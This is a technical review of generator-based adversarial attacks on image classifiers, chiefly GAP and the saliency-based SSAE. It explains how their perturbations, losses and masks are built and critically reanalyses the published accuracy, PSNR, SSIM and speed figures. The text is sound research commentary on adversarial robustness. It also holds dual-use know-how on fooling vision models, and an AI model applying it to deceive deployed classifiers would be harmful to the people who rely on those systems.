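To make a universal perturbation with GAP, the attacker feeds the generator a fixed pattern of random noise instead of a photograph. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, but the generator must now produce one output that works for the whole training set. After training, the attacker needs neither the generator nor the classifier, because attacking a new image only requires adding the perturbation to it.

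Two similar attacks, neither using a discriminator, appeared within days of GAP. Hayes and Danezis (2017) report in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* that they posted their paper 12 hours after GAP. Their network turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. They also scale its output, starting at about a tenth of the budget and raising the limit whenever training stalls, and add a penalty on the norm. *NAG* (2017) followed three days later, with a generator that can produce many different universal perturbations for one classifier. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), its loss has one term for fooling the classifier and one for making the perturbations differ in their effect on the classifier's internal features.

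### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAP on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They report the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The budgets in the table are L-infinity limits in grey levels.

| Classifier | Image-dependent, 7 | Image-dependent, 10 | Image-dependent, 13 | Universal, 10 |
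|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| Inception v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

The image-dependent form should never do worse than the universal one at the same size limit, because its generator could output the best universal perturbation for every image. On VGG-16 it did worse by about three points, so at least there, training fell short of what the generator could have achieved. On Inception v3, adapting the perturbation to the image raised the rate by almost 16 points. The gap was wider for targeted attacks on this classifier, where 89.1% of images received the chosen label in the image-dependent form and 52.0% in the universal form, averaged over ten random target labels.

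A trained network was usually better than the step-by-step algorithm at finding universal perturbations. With an L-infinity limit of 10, GAP beat the algorithm by 2.3 points on VGG-19 and by about 5 on VGG-16. (The paper's third comparison sets GAP on Inception v3 against the algorithm on GoogLeNet, so the networks differ.) With an L2 limit of 2,000, GAP was ahead on VGG-16 and VGG-19, the latter by 94.9% to 84.5%, but behind on ResNet-152, by 79.5% to 88.5%. Hayes and Danezis also had mixed results, although they claim to beat the algorithm consistently. On images kept out of training, their method was ahead on all six classifiers under the L-infinity limit, but the algorithm was ahead on four of the six under the L2 limit.

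Neither ATN nor GAP transferred reliably to classifiers it had not been trained against. An ATN that fooled its MNIST classifier on 82.5% of images fooled four others on only 8% to 29%, including 15.7% for one with the same architecture but different starting weights. Baluja and Fischer then trained against three classifiers at once, which raised the rates on the two still unseen from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained against more than one classifier, but gained less. Their universal perturbation for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images, and one made for VGG-16 and VGG-19 together fooled it on 54.1%. The gain may have been small because the two VGG networks are closely related.

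### What rescaling replaces and what it leaves open

With AdvGAN, the attacker has to balance the hinge loss and the discriminator against the adversarial loss. Rescaling removes this problem because it keeps every perturbation within the size limit from the first training step, however strongly the loss rewards fooling the classifier. The generator can then train on the adversarial loss alone, without a discriminator.

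Poursaeed and colleagues' attempt to add a discriminator fits this account, but it is weak evidence because they mention it in only one sentence, in the description of the universal attack, without figures or training details. Their blurring test is more informative. Merrigan and Smeaton's attack had survived blurring much better with a discriminator than without. GAP had no discriminator, and with a budget of 16, the strongest blur in the test undid 8% of its successful attacks, compared with 23% for an iterative version of FGSM. The two papers used different images and models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but GAP's result shows that an attack can resist some blurring without a discriminator.

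People may still notice a change that stays within a size limit. The budgets of 10 and 2,000 are about 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call perturbations of this size "quasi-imperceptible", but the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often see them.

Rescaling also does not affect where in the image the change goes. In the worked example, the factor was the same for all three pixels, so the sky pixel changed the most because it had the largest raw output, although people are most likely to notice changes in a smooth sky. Only the generator determines how the perturbation spreads, and GAP trains it solely to fool the classifier.

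The choice of norm affects the pattern. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving the sky alone would not permit a larger change to the dog. GAP's universal perturbations under this limit spread over the whole image and changed each pixel by the full amount allowed. An L2 limit applies to the image as a whole, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. With a limit of 2,000, an attacker can change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 5 levels, or change 400 values by 100 levels and leave the rest untouched. One of GAP's perturbations under an L2 limit had a bird-like shape in the top left. The generator had concentrated the change where it did most to fool the classifier, and the same shape would appear in that corner of every picture, even one with clear sky there.

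## How the saliency-based auto-encoder works

SSAE, which Lu and colleagues presented at the ACM Multimedia conference, differs from GAP in having a separate component that controls where the image changes. This component is a saliency mask, which the generator outputs along with the perturbation. The mask has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel and scales the perturbation there, so the generator can leave a clear sky almost untouched while changing a dog below it. SSAE's loss is also unusual in that it compares feature vectors, the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and needs no labels.

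### From image to perturbation

SSAE has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder has a 7 by 7 convolution, two 3 by 3 convolutions and six residual blocks. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, which makes deep networks easier to train.

Both decoders take the encoder's features as input. Each has two 3 by 3 transposed convolutions, which can enlarge small feature maps, and a final transposed convolution that produces the output. The perturbation decoder outputs three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The mask decoder has nearly the same design but outputs only one value per pixel, so the mask scales all three colours equally. "Symmetric" in the name refers to this pair of decoders. "Auto-encoder" refers only to the network's shape, because SSAE, like a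 perturbation ATN, computes a change to the image instead of reconstructing it.

The raw perturbation $G_N(x)$ may be large enough to see, so Lu and colleagues cap each value separately. Their formula, with $\varepsilon$ for the cap, is

$$N(x) = \min\big(|G_N(x)|,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and note that a larger cap makes the attack stronger and the images worse.

A cap of 0.1 allows a smaller change than 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, because SSAE adds the perturbation to a normalised image. To normalise the image, the attacker subtracts each colour's average and divides by its standard deviation, then reverses this step at the end. In collections of photographs the standard deviation is typically 0.2 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a change of 0.1 in normalised units comes to 5 or 6 grey levels.

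Lu and colleagues do not give their constants, but their scores fit this reading. They report a PSNR of 82.1 for FGSM, which changes every value by the full cap. A change of 5 levels should give 34 dB. Using 255 as the peak value in the formula while measuring the differences on a 0-to-1 scale would add the remaining 48 dB, since $20\log_{10} 255$ is about 48.1. If the cap were a tenth of the full pixel range, or about 25 levels, the same mismatch would have given a PSNR of 68.

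The mask decoder's raw output $m$ can also take any value. SSAE scales it so that the lowest value in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$M = \frac{m - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)}$$

The perturbation is the product $N(x) \cdot M$, pixel by pixel, and the attacker adds it to the image. The three pixels from the GAP example show the difference that a mask can make. The raw mask values here are made up, and the capped values keep their signs:

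| Pixel | Raw perturbation | After the cap | Raw mask | Scaled mask | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | +0.50 | +0.10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.20 | −0.10 | 3 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Grass | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.025 |

With GAP, the sky pixel changed the most. Here it does not change at all, although its raw perturbation is still the largest.

The scaling sets the mask's values relative to each image. Every mask has at least one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so the mask decoder can't weaken the whole perturbation for an image that is easy to attack. A single extreme value can also compress the other values into a narrow range. Raw values of 0, 1, 2 and 100 become 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, which would leave one pixel with nearly all of the change. GAP's rescaling has a similar weakness.

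### The sign of the change

The cap as printed has an odd consequence. The absolute value turns −0.20 into +0.20 before the cap reduces it to +0.10, so the attack could brighten pixels but never darken them. (The table above assumes that this is a mistake.)

An attack that only brightens pixels could still work, but it would be weaker. In the toy example for FGSM, darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 moved the score $s$ from 20 to −60 and changed the label from "cat" to "dog". Brightening pixel 2 alone moves it to −12, which still gives "dog". But if the image had started at $s = 40$, brightening alone would lower $s$ only to 8, leaving the label as "cat", while FGSM would lower it to −40.

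The published scores suggest that SSAE changed pixels in both directions. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, its images for attacking the classifier ResNet18 have a PSNR of 82.3, almost the same as FGSM's 82.1, so nearly every value must have moved by close to the full 5 levels. If all of them had moved up, the picture would have become almost uniformly brighter, which barely lowers SSIM. The grey patch in the introduction still scored 0.999 after such a change. But SSAE's SSIM is 0.86, the same as FGSM's, and FGSM moves pixels both ways.

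*Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack on speaker recognition that uses nearly the same design, and its formula for the perturbation has no absolute value. This also suggests that the absolute value in the SSAE paper's formula is probably a mistake, written in place of clipping each value to the range from −0.1 to 0.1.

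Clipping also affects training. Where the raw perturbation exceeds the cap, changing it slightly doesn't change the image, so the perturbation decoder gets no gradient through that value. The mask decoder still gets a gradient there and can learn to weaken the perturbation. GAP's rescaling doesn't block gradients in this way.

### Why the mask is learned

A simpler way to keep the perturbation off the background would be to crop it to the object's outline, which could come from Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a picture and marks the pixels of each. Lu and colleagues object that the perturbation would then stop abruptly at the object's edge, which sometimes makes it easier to see. An outline also gives every pixel of the object the same weight, while a classifier may depend much more on a dog's face than on its back.

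Another advantage of a learned mask, which the paper does not mention, is that SSAE can learn to put the change wherever it helps the attack, including outside the object. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, changing the water may be an effective attack, but a mask that followed the boat's outline would rule it out.

The mask doesn't necessarily cover what a person would call the object. Lu and colleagues describe the regions with values near 1 as relevant to the label, but training never compares the mask with a label or an outline. The mask decoder learns only from how the masked perturbation changes the classifier's features and from a penalty on the mask's size.

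### The three losses

In each training step, the original image $x$ and the perturbed image $x'$ both go through the frozen classifier, but only as far as the feature vector, $T(x)$ or $T(x')$. The angular loss for one image is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{angular} = 1 + \frac{T(x) \cdot T(x')}{\|T(x)\|\,\|T(x')\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising the loss turns the features away from their original direction. (A floor of $10^{-12}$ under the fraction prevents division by zero.)

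The norm loss penalises any difference in length between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{norm} = \big(\|T(x)\| - \|T(x')\|\big)^2$$

Lu and colleagues call this separate treatment of direction and length "angle-norm disentanglement". The last loss is the Frobenius norm of the mask, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all rows $r$ and columns $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \sqrt{\sum_{r,c} M_{r,c}^2}$$

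The total, which they add up over the images in a batch, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{angular} + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_{norm} + \mathcal{L}_f), \qquad \alpha = 0.0001$$

Suppose a classifier computes only two features, which its final layer uses as the scores for "cat" and "dog", respectively. An image with the features (4, 1) gets the label "cat". The attack changes the features to (1, 4), so the label becomes "dog". Both vectors have a length of $\sqrt{17}$, so the norm loss is zero. The cosine between them is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/17, or about 0.47, which lowers the angular loss from 2 to 1.47.

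If the attack had instead halved the features to (2, 0.5), the cosine would still be 1 and "cat" would still have the higher score. Changing only the length can't flip the label here because it multiplies both scores by the same number. Most final layers also add a constant to each score, so length can matter a little, but direction matters more.

None of the three losses uses a label or the classifier's prediction. An attacker can therefore train SSAE on unlabelled photographs and use it against systems that have no fixed list of labels, such as those that match pedestrians across cameras. However, the attack is untargeted, because the angular loss pushes the features away from their original direction but not toward any particular new one. If the classifier was wrong about the original image, the attack may even happen to correct the error.

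The angular loss is also only indirectly connected to the label. If the toy classifier had a third feature that neither score uses, the attack could change (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 3.57), which has the same length and a cosine of 0.5 with the original. The loss would then be 1.5, almost as low as for the successful attack, but "cat" would still lead by 2 to 0.5. Conversely, changing (2.1, 2) to (2, 2.1) flips the label, but the cosine is 0.999, so the loss stays high. Against a classifier, a loss that uses the final layer's scores would be more direct.

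The angular loss reduces the averaging problem that affects cross-entropy because the cosine has a limited range, so no single image can dominate the average.

For many classifiers, the angular loss can cover only half the range its formula suggests. ResNet18, for example, computes its features with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then averages them over positions in the image, so none of its features are negative. The cosine therefore cannot fall below 0, and the loss cannot fall below 1. To reach that minimum, every feature that was active in the original would have to be zero in the perturbed image. The limit is not exact for EfficientNet-B0, another classifier that Lu and colleagues attacked, because its activation function allows slightly negative values. The narrower range does not harm the attack, since labels can flip well before the vectors are at right angles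 and the constant 1 does not affect the gradient. But a loss of 1.2 is much closer to the best possible result than it would be if the feature vectors could point in opposite directions.

### Training in two phases

Lu and colleagues train SSAE on the angular loss alone for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, and then on all three losses for another 20. They start with the angular loss because, they say, the mask loss tends to dominate when all the losses apply from the start. They use batches of 16 images and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001.

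The likely explanation is that the cosine is flat near its peak, so small perturbations barely reduce the angular loss. The mask loss is also small, because its weight is 0.0001. A mask for a 224 by 224 image with every value at 1 has a Frobenius norm of 224, which adds only 0.0224 to the total loss. But if the first perturbations turn the features by one degree, the angular loss falls by only 0.00015, while shrinking a full mask by 1% lowers the total by 0.00022. At this stage, the generator reduces the total loss more by weakening the perturbation than by keeping it. Once the features have turned by 60 degrees, the angular loss has fallen by 0.5, far more than the 0.0224 penalty for a full mask.

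FGSM depends on a nonzero gradient at the original image, which cross-entropy usually has. It would do nothing with the angular loss, because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image and the gradient is therefore zero.

In the second phase, the two added losses make small corrections. If the length of a feature vector fell from 30 to 20, the squared difference of 100 would add only 0.01 to the total loss. The generator will therefore restore the length or shrink the mask only where doing so barely affects the angle.

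Penalising the Frobenius norm makes the mask smaller but does not favour a few strong pixels over many weak ones, although Lu and colleagues say it makes the mask more concentrated. Setting four pixels to 0.5 gives a norm of 1, and so does setting one pixel to 1 and the others to 0, yet the four weak pixels allow twice as much change in total. As long as each pixel's effect on the loss is roughly proportional to its change, the best mask with a given norm is proportional to those effects, so a pixel with half the effect gets half the value. Penalising the plain sum of the mask values would instead tend to switch pixels fully on or off. The Frobenius norm is therefore better suited to producing a mask with soft edges and graded weights than a concentrated one.

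The penalty also favours larger perturbations with smaller mask values. A perturbation of 0.05 with a mask value of 1 changes a pixel by as much as a perturbation of 0.10 with a mask value of 0.5, but the second combination has the lower mask loss. Training should therefore push the perturbation decoder's output towards the cap and leave the mask to set the strength of the change.

### Feature length and appearance

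Lu and colleagues give a visual reason for the norm loss. They assume that the less the features change, the more deceptive the image is, so they keep the features' length as constant as they can. The case for treating direction and length differently comes partly from *Angular Visual Hardness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which compared classifiers with people.

Chen and colleagues measure human judgement by the share of annotators who chose a picture as an example of its category. They compute an angular score by dividing the angle between a picture's feature vector and the final layer's weights for the correct class by the sum of the angles to the weights of all classes. On 29,987 ImageNet pictures, the strength of this score's rank correlation with the human measure was 0.36 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.325 for the classifier's confidence and only 0.0017 for the length of the feature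 vector. They found that the length keeps growing during training after the angular score has stopped improving, and they argue that the angle decides the class.

This is a fair reason to attack the angle, though 0.36 is hardly the high correlation that Lu and colleagues cite. It doesn't support the norm loss, because length has almost no correlation with how people judge a picture. There is therefore little reason to expect that preserving length will preserve the picture's appearance. The human measure also doesn't track visible changes, since people can easily recognise a noisy photograph of a dog and still see the noise.

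Lu and colleagues also cite Norm-Aware Embedding, a method for finding a particular person in photographs. According to *Swap Path Network for Robust Person Search Pre-training* (2024), it computes classification scores from the length of the feature vector. This is a precedent for using length and direction separately, but again not for linking length to appearance.

Their own evidence for the claim that the features are distributed mainly by angle is a t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 features. t-SNE arranges vectors with many components on a flat page so that neighbours stay close together. It does not preserve directions from the origin, so the plot can show that the classes form clusters but not that angle separates them. Chen and colleagues give a better illustration, because they trained a network with only two features on MNIST and could plot directions and lengths directly.

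Other research shows that images can look alike to people but have different features inside a network, and the reverse. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that changes an image only slightly but gives it internal features similar to those of a quite different image. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes images built to produce the same internal activations as a natural image. When researchers matched the activations at a late stage of the network, people often could not recognise the resulting image.

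Equal length is also a far weaker condition than equal features. In the two-feature example, every point on a quarter circle through (4, 1) has the right length, including (1, 4), which the classifier labels as a different animal. In SSAE, the cap and the mask limit the visible change, not the norm loss. The norm loss might have another use, such as hiding the attack from a defence that flags feature vectors of unusual length, but Lu and colleagues do not test this.

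### Which parts have evidence behind them

Lu and colleagues' evidence for the mask is a set of randomly chosen images from Imagenette and from Market1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs, each shown with its mask and perturbation. They report that mask values are close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere, and that the mask also works on a picture with many objects. They find the perturbations less conspicuous with the mask than without it.

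That last comparison favours any mask. No mask value exceeds 1, so multiplying by the mask can only make the perturbation fainter, and usually weakens the attack too. A fairer test would lower the cap on an unmasked perturbation until its PSNR matched the masked one's, then compare how often each fools the classifier and how easily people notice it.

They could also have tested directly whether the mask marks the regions that matter to the classifier, as they describe it, by comparing the masks with Grad-CAM maps from before the attack. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image on which a label depends, and they used it to show that these parts change completely after the attack.

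The PSNR scores cast doubt on how much the mask reduced the perturbation in images other than those shown. The difference between two PSNR scores gives the ratio of the perturbations' typical sizes. If FGSM used the full budget, SSAE's changes on Imagenette were 43% to 68% of that budget, depending on the classifier, so the mask or the perturbation decoder must have reduced the change considerably. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, they were 93% to 99%. On these two datasets, the mask could have removed the change from at most about an eighth of the average image, even if every other pixel changed by the full budget, and most photographs have more background than that.

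The small weight on the mask loss may explain the result for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a full mask adds 0.0032 to the total loss, a seventh of the amount for Imagenette. But the Caltech101 images were as large as those from Imagenette, so the weight can't be the whole explanation.

No table in the SSAE paper shows results without the mask, without the norm loss or with a discriminator. One more experiment, adding a discriminator and changing nothing else, would have tested the paper's main claim that the attack does not need one. Yao and colleagues ran some of the missing comparisons on their speech attack, removing the mask decoder and the angular loss.

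## SSAE against image classifiers: accuracy, visual quality and speed

Lu and colleagues tested the complete attack, with the mask and all three losses, against five convolutional classifiers: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. They trained each classifier on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Caltech101, which gives fifteen test cases. They added Imagenette and Caltech101, whose images are 224 by 224 pixels, because CIFAR-10 images, at 32 by 32, are too small for people to notice a perturbation.

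These are white-box tests, in which the attacker trains SSAE against a classifier and then attacks that same classifier. The rival attacks are AdvGAN, PGD and FGSM, the last two from advertorch, a public library of attacks. The tests measured each classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | PGD | FGSM | AdvGAN | SSAE |
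|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 95.4% | 28.0% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of all five | 94.9% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 10.1% |
| Imagenette | ResNet18 | 94.0% | 78.4% | 8.9% | 94.0% | 11.1% |
| Imagenette | Mean of all five | 91.1% | 67.7% | 12.2% | 61.1% | 12.3% |
| Caltech101 | ResNet18 | 72.1% | 64.5% | 14.1% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Caltech101 | Mean of all five | 66.1% | 53.4% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 8.4% |

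On CIFAR-10, SSAE was the strongest attack on three of the five classifiers. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 95.4% to 8.2%, so it fooled the classifier on at least 91% of the images ResNet18 had labelled correctly. FGSM was slightly stronger on EfficientNet-B0, where it lowered accuracy to 10.2%, against 11.4% for SSAE. PGD was stronger on GoogLeNet (12.7% against 19.8%).

On Imagenette, SSAE and FGSM were about equally strong. FGSM lowered the accuracy of ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 by one to two points more than SSAE did. SSAE was stronger than FGSM on the other two classifiers, although AdvGAN beat both attacks on DenseNet121, reducing its accuracy to 10.8%. Imagenette has ten classes, so SSAE and FGSM reduced most of these classifiers to about the accuracy of random guessing.

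SSAE's lead over FGSM on Caltech101 comes from GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, whose accuracy fell to between 3% and 7% under SSAE and between 10% and 16% under FGSM. The classifiers were weak even before the attacks, and DenseNet121 labelled only 54.9% of the clean images correctly. Lu and colleagues say they randomly chose 20 images as the test set. They probably mean 20 per category, since accuracy on 20 images could only be a multiple of 5%. That would make about 2,000 images, too few to show a real difference between the ResNet18 results of 14.1%, 14.3% and 14.8%. Lu and colleagues report one figure for each case and don't show how much it varies over repeated runs.

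### How much each attack changed the images

Comparing accuracy is only fair if the attacks make changes of similar size. Lu and colleagues say they used the same cap of 0.1, which is about 5 grey levels on normalised images, but their PSNR scores show that the actual sizes were very different.

FGSM's score of 82.1 dB, the same in all fifteen cases, is about 48.1 dB too high for a change of 5 levels. If the mismatch between the peak value and the pixel scale affects every score equally, a reported score $P$ corresponds to a root-mean-square change, in grey levels, of

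$$255 \times 10^{-(P - 48.1)/20}$$

The root-mean-square change is the square root of the MSE. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, it comes to 5.1 levels for FGSM, 3.2 for SSAE, 0.13 for PGD and 0.002 for AdvGAN. These are the ranges over all five classifiers:

| Dataset | PGD | FGSM | AdvGAN | SSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 21.3–22.5 | 4.9–5.0 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 | 5.1 | 0.001–0.002 on three classifiers, 4.1–4.2 on two | 2.2–3.5 |
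| Caltech101 | 0.13 | 5.1 | 12.0–13.0 | 4.8–5.0 |

The scores Lu and colleagues report may instead be twice the true PSNR. The caption of the results table mentions applying "20*log" to the PSNR, but the usual formula takes 10 times the logarithm of a squared ratio. Taking 20 times the logarithm of that same squared ratio would double every score. FGSM's true PSNR would then be 41 dB and its change only 2.3 levels.

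The SSIM scores make this unlikely. If a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of $n$ levels is unrelated to the picture, it leaves the covariance in a window about the same and adds $n^2$ to the variance of the changed image. With $\sigma$ for the window's original standard deviation, the SSIM formula then becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 + 58.5}{2\sigma^2 + 58.5 + n^2}$$

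The score is lowest in a flat window, where $\sigma$ is zero. With a change of 2.3 levels, that minimum is 0.92, which is higher than FGSM's average of 0.86 to 0.88 on Imagenette and Caltech101. With 5.1 levels, the minimum is 0.69, so an average of 0.87 is quite possible for photographs that mix flat and busy areas.

This reconstruction uses only the published scores. Lu and colleagues also released code, and checking the functions that compute PSNR and run PGD would show whether the reconstruction is right. A smaller uncertainty is whether they averaged the MSE or the PSNR of individual images. If they averaged the PSNR, the true root-mean-square changes are somewhat larger than in the table, at least for attacks that change some images more than others.

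### PGD used a fraction of the budget

PGD's accuracy figures would be surprising even without the PSNR scores. On Imagenette, PGD left ResNet18 with 78.4% accuracy, while FGSM left it with 8.9%. FGSM is PGD with a single full-sized step from the original image, so PGD with more steps and the same limit should usually be at least as strong on the classifier that supplies the gradients. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the ten-step attack was far stronger than the single-step one on its surrogate. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* likewise reports that well-guided attacks with many steps achieve higher error rates than single-step ones, including on unseen models.

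The most likely explanation is that PGD ran under a limit on the L2 norm instead of a limit on each pixel. advertorch includes both versions. A per-pixel limit allows the same average change at any image size, but an L2 limit applies to the whole image, so a larger image gets a smaller change per value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one. With the same L2 norm, the root-mean-square change should be 7 times smaller, which raises the PSNR by 16.9 dB. PGD's PSNR is 97.0 dB on CIFAR-10 and 113.9 dB on Caltech101, a difference of 16.9 dB. On Imagenette it is 114.0 to 114.1 dB.

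In each case, the L2 norm of the perturbation comes to about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 7.8 for FGSM on the larger images. (In normalised units, PGD's norm would be about 1, which doesn't match the stated cap of 0.1 either.)

A per-pixel PGD that ran badly would not produce such small changes. By default, advertorch starts PGD from a random perturbation. If that perturbation is spread evenly between −5.1 and +5.1 levels, its root-mean-square size is 2.9 levels before the first step, more than 20 times the change PGD made on Imagenette. Too few steps do not explain the small changes either, because PGD took 20 to 27 times as long per image as FGSM, roughly as expected with the library's default of 40 steps.

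Saving an image as an ordinary file might erase some of PGD's perturbations, because it rounds values to whole grey levels. A change of 0.13 levels spread evenly over the picture would be lost, but a change with the same L2 norm that altered only about 2,500 of the 150,528 values, by one level each, would survive. PGD reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on Imagenette from 93.7% to 49.0%, which suggests that the test used unrounded images or that the change was concentrated on relatively few values.

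Lu and colleagues conclude that PGD has the best visual quality and the worst attack ability. Both results follow from how little PGD changed the images. On CIFAR-10, where the same L2 norm allows more change per value, PGD beat FGSM on three of five classifiers with less than a fifth of the change, and beat SSAE on GoogLeNet with about a fifth of the change. With the full 5 levels of change, PGD would very probably have beaten SSAE on every CIFAR-10 classifier, though this is untested.

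### AdvGAN changed too little or too much

On Imagenette, AdvGAN did not change the accuracy of ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0 or MobileNetV2. Its PSNR scores on these classifiers, from 149.7 to 157.3 dB, correspond to changes of one or two thousandths of a grey level. The generator had learned to output almost nothing, so these three cases in effect compare SSAE with no attack.

Size does not explain AdvGAN's failure on the three classifiers well, although Lu and colleagues describe them as lightweight networks. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, more than DenseNet121, on which AdvGAN worked better than any other attack. AdvGAN also partly worked against the same three architectures on the other two datasets, where it reduced accuracy to between 14% and 53%.

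On CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, by contrast, AdvGAN's changes are too large for a cap of 5 levels. Its root-mean-square change on CIFAR-10 is 21 to 23 levels, and the largest single change must be at least that big. A cap of 0.1 on unnormalised images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, would be about 25 levels and would allow these changes. Lu and colleagues may have used such a cap, but they don't describe how they limited AdvGAN.

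SSAE left classifiers with lower accuracy than this version of AdvGAN did in 10 of the 12 cases where AdvGAN produced a real perturbation, even though AdvGAN had the advantage of larger changes. SSAE did better on all five CIFAR-10 classifiers and on four of the five for Caltech101, with less than half the change. On Imagenette, AdvGAN produced a real perturbation for only two classifiers. SSAE was stronger on GoogLeNet with a smaller change, but on DenseNet121 it left 19.2% accuracy with a change of 2.2 levels, while AdvGAN left 10.8% with 4.2.

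The SSAE paper's version of AdvGAN was not a good one, however. Xiao and colleagues' version had almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10 in a harder, targeted attack with changes limited to 8 levels. In the SSAE paper, AdvGAN only had to cause any error, with more than twice that much change, yet classifiers still labelled 19% to 53% of the images correctly. The classifiers were different, but such a large gap suggests that better training would have made AdvGAN a much stronger competitor to SSAE.

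On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN's SSIM is almost as high as FGSM's (0.94 to 0.95 against 0.96), although its changes are four times as large. By the approximation above, a perturbation of 21 levels with FGSM's fine-grained pattern would score below 0.6. AdvGAN therefore probably made smooth changes, such as shifts in brightness or colour over large areas, which barely lower SSIM. People might well notice a shift of 21 levels. On Caltech101, AdvGAN's SSIM is only 0.61 to 0.68 with changes of 12 to 13 levels, which fits a rougher pattern.

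### SSAE's image quality compared with FGSM's

FGSM is the only rival that used the stated budget throughout. SSAE's changes were nearly the same size as FGSM's on CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, and the SSIM scores were about equal (0.96 to 0.97 for SSAE against 0.96 on CIFAR-10, and 0.86 to 0.88 against 0.86 on Caltech101). SSAE was still the stronger attack in seven of ten cases, with a 41-point difference on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper for SSAE's strength, although FGSM is a weak standard for a white-box attack because it takes only a single step.

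On Imagenette, SSAE reduced accuracy about as much as FGSM but changed the images less and preserved their quality better. Its SSIM was 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.87 to 0.88 for FGSM.

SSAE's smaller changes account for nearly all of this difference in SSIM. For ResNet18, FGSM scores 0.87 with $n = 5.1$, so in the approximation $2\sigma^2 + 58.5$ is about 174 for a typical window. Reducing the same perturbation evenly to SSAE's 3.2 levels makes $n^2$ about 10 and raises the score to 174/184, or 0.95, the same as SSAE's. (Treating some windows as flat and the rest as busy gives 0.94.) The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of SSAE's score for the other four classifiers.

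The saliency mask is supposed to improve appearance by moving the perturbation away from the background. Noise lowers SSIM much more in flat areas than in busy ones, so a mask that protected clear skies and changed textured objects should have raised SSIM above the score for an evenly weakened perturbation. The gain was at most 0.01. The mask may still have helped by making the perturbation smaller, as a lower cap would also do, or by protecting backgrounds that were as busy as the objects.

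It is unclear whether FGSM would have kept its strength with changes of 3.2 levels. A smaller step usually weakens the attack, but FGSM can also overshoot, so it might weaken less than expected. Rerunning FGSM with a cap of about 0.06 instead of 0.1 would answer this in minutes.

Lu and colleagues also report multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM), which repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images. Shrinking averages out fine noise, so this score separates the attacks less well. On Imagenette, SSAE scores 0.99 or 1.0 and FGSM mostly 0.97 or 0.98. AdvGAN's images for Caltech101 still score 0.95 or 0.96, although their ordinary SSIM is below 0.7.

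### Speed and memory

The speed tests used a GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016, and processed one Imagenette picture at a time. The table shows the results for the fastest and the slowest of the five classifiers:

| Attack | Images a second, ResNet18 | Images a second, DenseNet121 | Memory, ResNet18 | Memory, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 60.9 | 16.0 | 741 MiB | 1,251 MiB |
| SSAE | 27.1 | 11.7 | 773 MiB | 1,283 MiB |
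| FGSM | 11.5 | 1.56 | 1,579 MiB | 6,559 MiB |
| PGD | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1,437 MiB | 6,461 MiB |

SSAE was 2.4 times as fast as FGSM on ResNet18 and 7.5 times as fast on DenseNet121. It was 63 times as fast as PGD on ResNet18 and about 146 times as fast on DenseNet121. AdvGAN was faster than SSAE.

SSAE took 37 milliseconds per image for ResNet18 and 85 for DenseNet121, even though its trained generator runs without the classifier. AdvGAN's time rose by about as much. The timings therefore probably include running each image through the classifier, perhaps to check whether the attack worked. An attacker who only wants the images could skip this step, which would make the generators' speed advantage over gradient attacks larger than the table shows.

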